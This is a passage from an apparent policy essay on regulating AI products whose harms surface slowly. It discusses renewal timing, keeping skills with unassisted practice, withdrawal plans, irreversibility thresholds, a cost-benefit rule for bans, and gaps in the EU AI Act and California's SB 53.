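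Periodic approvals can also be badly timed for catching slow harms. If a product needs approval every two years and its harm takes seven years to trace, regulators would renew it in years two, four and six with no sign of trouble. If the product becomes too costly to withdraw after eight years, the next renewal comes just as regulators lose the option to refuse it. The earlier renewals might even do damage by making the product look safer than anyone knew it to be.

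Organisations can also preserve the skills they would need without AI. In 2013 American aviation regulators encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because pilots were relying so much on automation. A hospital could similarly have doctors perform one colonoscopy in ten without AI. If it chose those examinations at random, it could also regularly measure the doctors' unassisted skill.

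But patients lose the benefit of AI when doctors practise without it. In the randomised trial of AI in colonoscopy, AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by about 14 percentage points. At that rate, a hospital that did one examination in ten without AI would find adenomas in about 14 fewer patients out of every 1,000. Practising on simulators might avoid some of these misses. New doctors would also need to train without AI for a while before using it, because practice can't preserve a skill they never learned.

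A withdrawal plan makes it easier to stop using a product. Rowe and colleagues recommend that companies give advance notice before they withdraw an AI companion, phase it out gradually and let users keep their chat histories. OpenAI's experience gives some support for advance notice. Its sudden removal of GPT-4o failed within days, but a second attempt with about two weeks' notice succeeded. The newer models had also improved by then, so notice may not have been the main reason.

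Hospitals and firms need their own plans for working without AI, and they need to test them. Bernardi and colleagues suggest drills for restarting the power grid after a cyberattack. A company could switch off its AI for a day each year and see what stopped working. If the customer service department couldn't answer calls, managers would learn how dependent they had become while some of the former staff might still be willing to return. No plan can bring back model weights once they are published, so developers have to decide beforehand whether to accept that.

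Bernardi and colleagues place measures like these in a repeating three-step cycle. Society identifies and assesses risks, does the same for possible responses, then puts the best responses into practice and measures whether they work. Because the first step includes forecasting, the cycle can begin before anyone has been harmed. For the risk that people gradually hand important decisions to AI, their suggestions include keeping AI out of certain roles until it has proved trustworthy and checking its most important decisions before anyone acts on them.

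Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing AI in stages partly because it gives society more time for this cycle. That is a better argument for gradual deployment than the hope that slow harms will appear between stages. But society has to use the extra time, and they warn that it may not if people don't share an understanding of the risk, institutions lack money or expertise, or countries fail to coordinate.

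### Preventing a harm before anyone has seen it

Sometimes none of these measures is enough. For example, a harm might take 20 years to trace, while people become unable to give up the product after eight. A better study might reduce the 20 years to 15, but that is still too late, so the remaining option is to prevent the harm.

An irreversibility threshold is a rule for deciding when to require prevention instead of relying on correction. Regulators would rely on correction even for serious harms, if people can trace and undo them in time. They would require prevention when feedback latency and response lag together are likely to exceed the time to entrenchment and the harm itself is permanent. A harm that appears late but can be treated, or one that is permanent but appears quickly in a small trial, would not cross the threshold.

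The main objection is that regulators would have to act on weak evidence and could block very useful products. Let p be the chance that the product is harmful, L the net loss if it is, and B the benefit if it isn't. Blocking the product is better than releasing it permanently if

L / B > (1 − p) / p.

The possible loss, L, has to be more than three times the possible benefit if p is 25 per cent, more than 19 times if p is 5 per cent, and more than 99 times if p is 1 per cent. For a late harm, p and L are both guesses, so anyone who can imagine a large enough disaster could use this rule to block almost anything.

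A ban can also prevent people from discovering that it was a mistake, because the fear behind it goes untested if nobody may use the product. This is a good reason to allow carefully monitored trials with adults who agree to take part. Gans, in Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, argues for more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, while it is still possible to limit the damage.

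Developers can also look for possible harms before they build a product. *ECHO* (Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali, 2026) gives people and a language model short scenarios, such as a hiring system trained on unrepresentative data, and asks what harm might follow. This takes few resources and can be done early enough to change the design. But the answers show which harms seem plausible to people, and these may not be the harms that happen. A panel asked about CFCs in 1930, for example, would not have predicted damage to the ozone layer.

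The objection to prevention is much weaker when the restriction is narrow. For example, drivers could keep their cars when refiners had to stop adding lead to gasoline. A rule against companion chatbots that discourage children from ending a conversation would do very little harm if the fear proved wrong, while a ban on all chatbots for children could deprive millions of them of a good tutor. The threshold is therefore most useful for restricting particular features, because B is then small enough that even uncertain evidence can justify action.

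### What the two sides would accept

Defenders and critics of gradual deployment could agree on much of this. Views vary within each group, so the table is only a rough guide to where each would probably stand and to what existed in late 2026.

| Measure | People who favour learning from use | People who worry about late harms | Law or practice in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long holdouts | Yes, if few people miss out | Yes, for years | Some online platforms, mostly for business outcomes |
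| Early indicators | Yes, to decide on expansion | Yes, mainly as warnings | Routine on online platforms |
| Outside access to data | Mostly, with privacy safeguards | Yes, as a legal right | EU right to platform data; AI rules rely on self-assessment |
| Expansion tied to evidence | Yes, for severe risks | Yes, for slow social harms too | Developers' own rules for dangerous capabilities |
| Expiry dates | Doubtful, because of the cost | Yes | Pesticides, but not chatbots in general |
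| Practice without AI and withdrawal plans | Yes, as part of resilience | Yes | Up to each organisation |
| Prevention in advance | Only for catastrophic risks | Also for late, permanent social harms | A few EU bans, such as on social scoring |

The biggest disagreement is over who should bear the burden of uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen society's defences than restrict a product because of a forecast. Li and colleagues would ask the maker of a permanent personal adviser for long-term evidence, even if that delayed a useful product. A holdout, which withholds the product from a small comparison group, is a reasonable compromise because most people get the product while researchers collect the evidence, but it protects only the comparison group.

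Existing AI laws do little to settle this. The EU's AI Act will require companies to monitor high-risk systems after release, but those duties had not yet taken effect in November 2026, and they don't cover most everyday uses of a chatbot. California's SB 53 focuses on catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A gradual loss of skill among doctors could kill far more than 50 people and still fall outside that definition, because no single incident would have caused the deaths.
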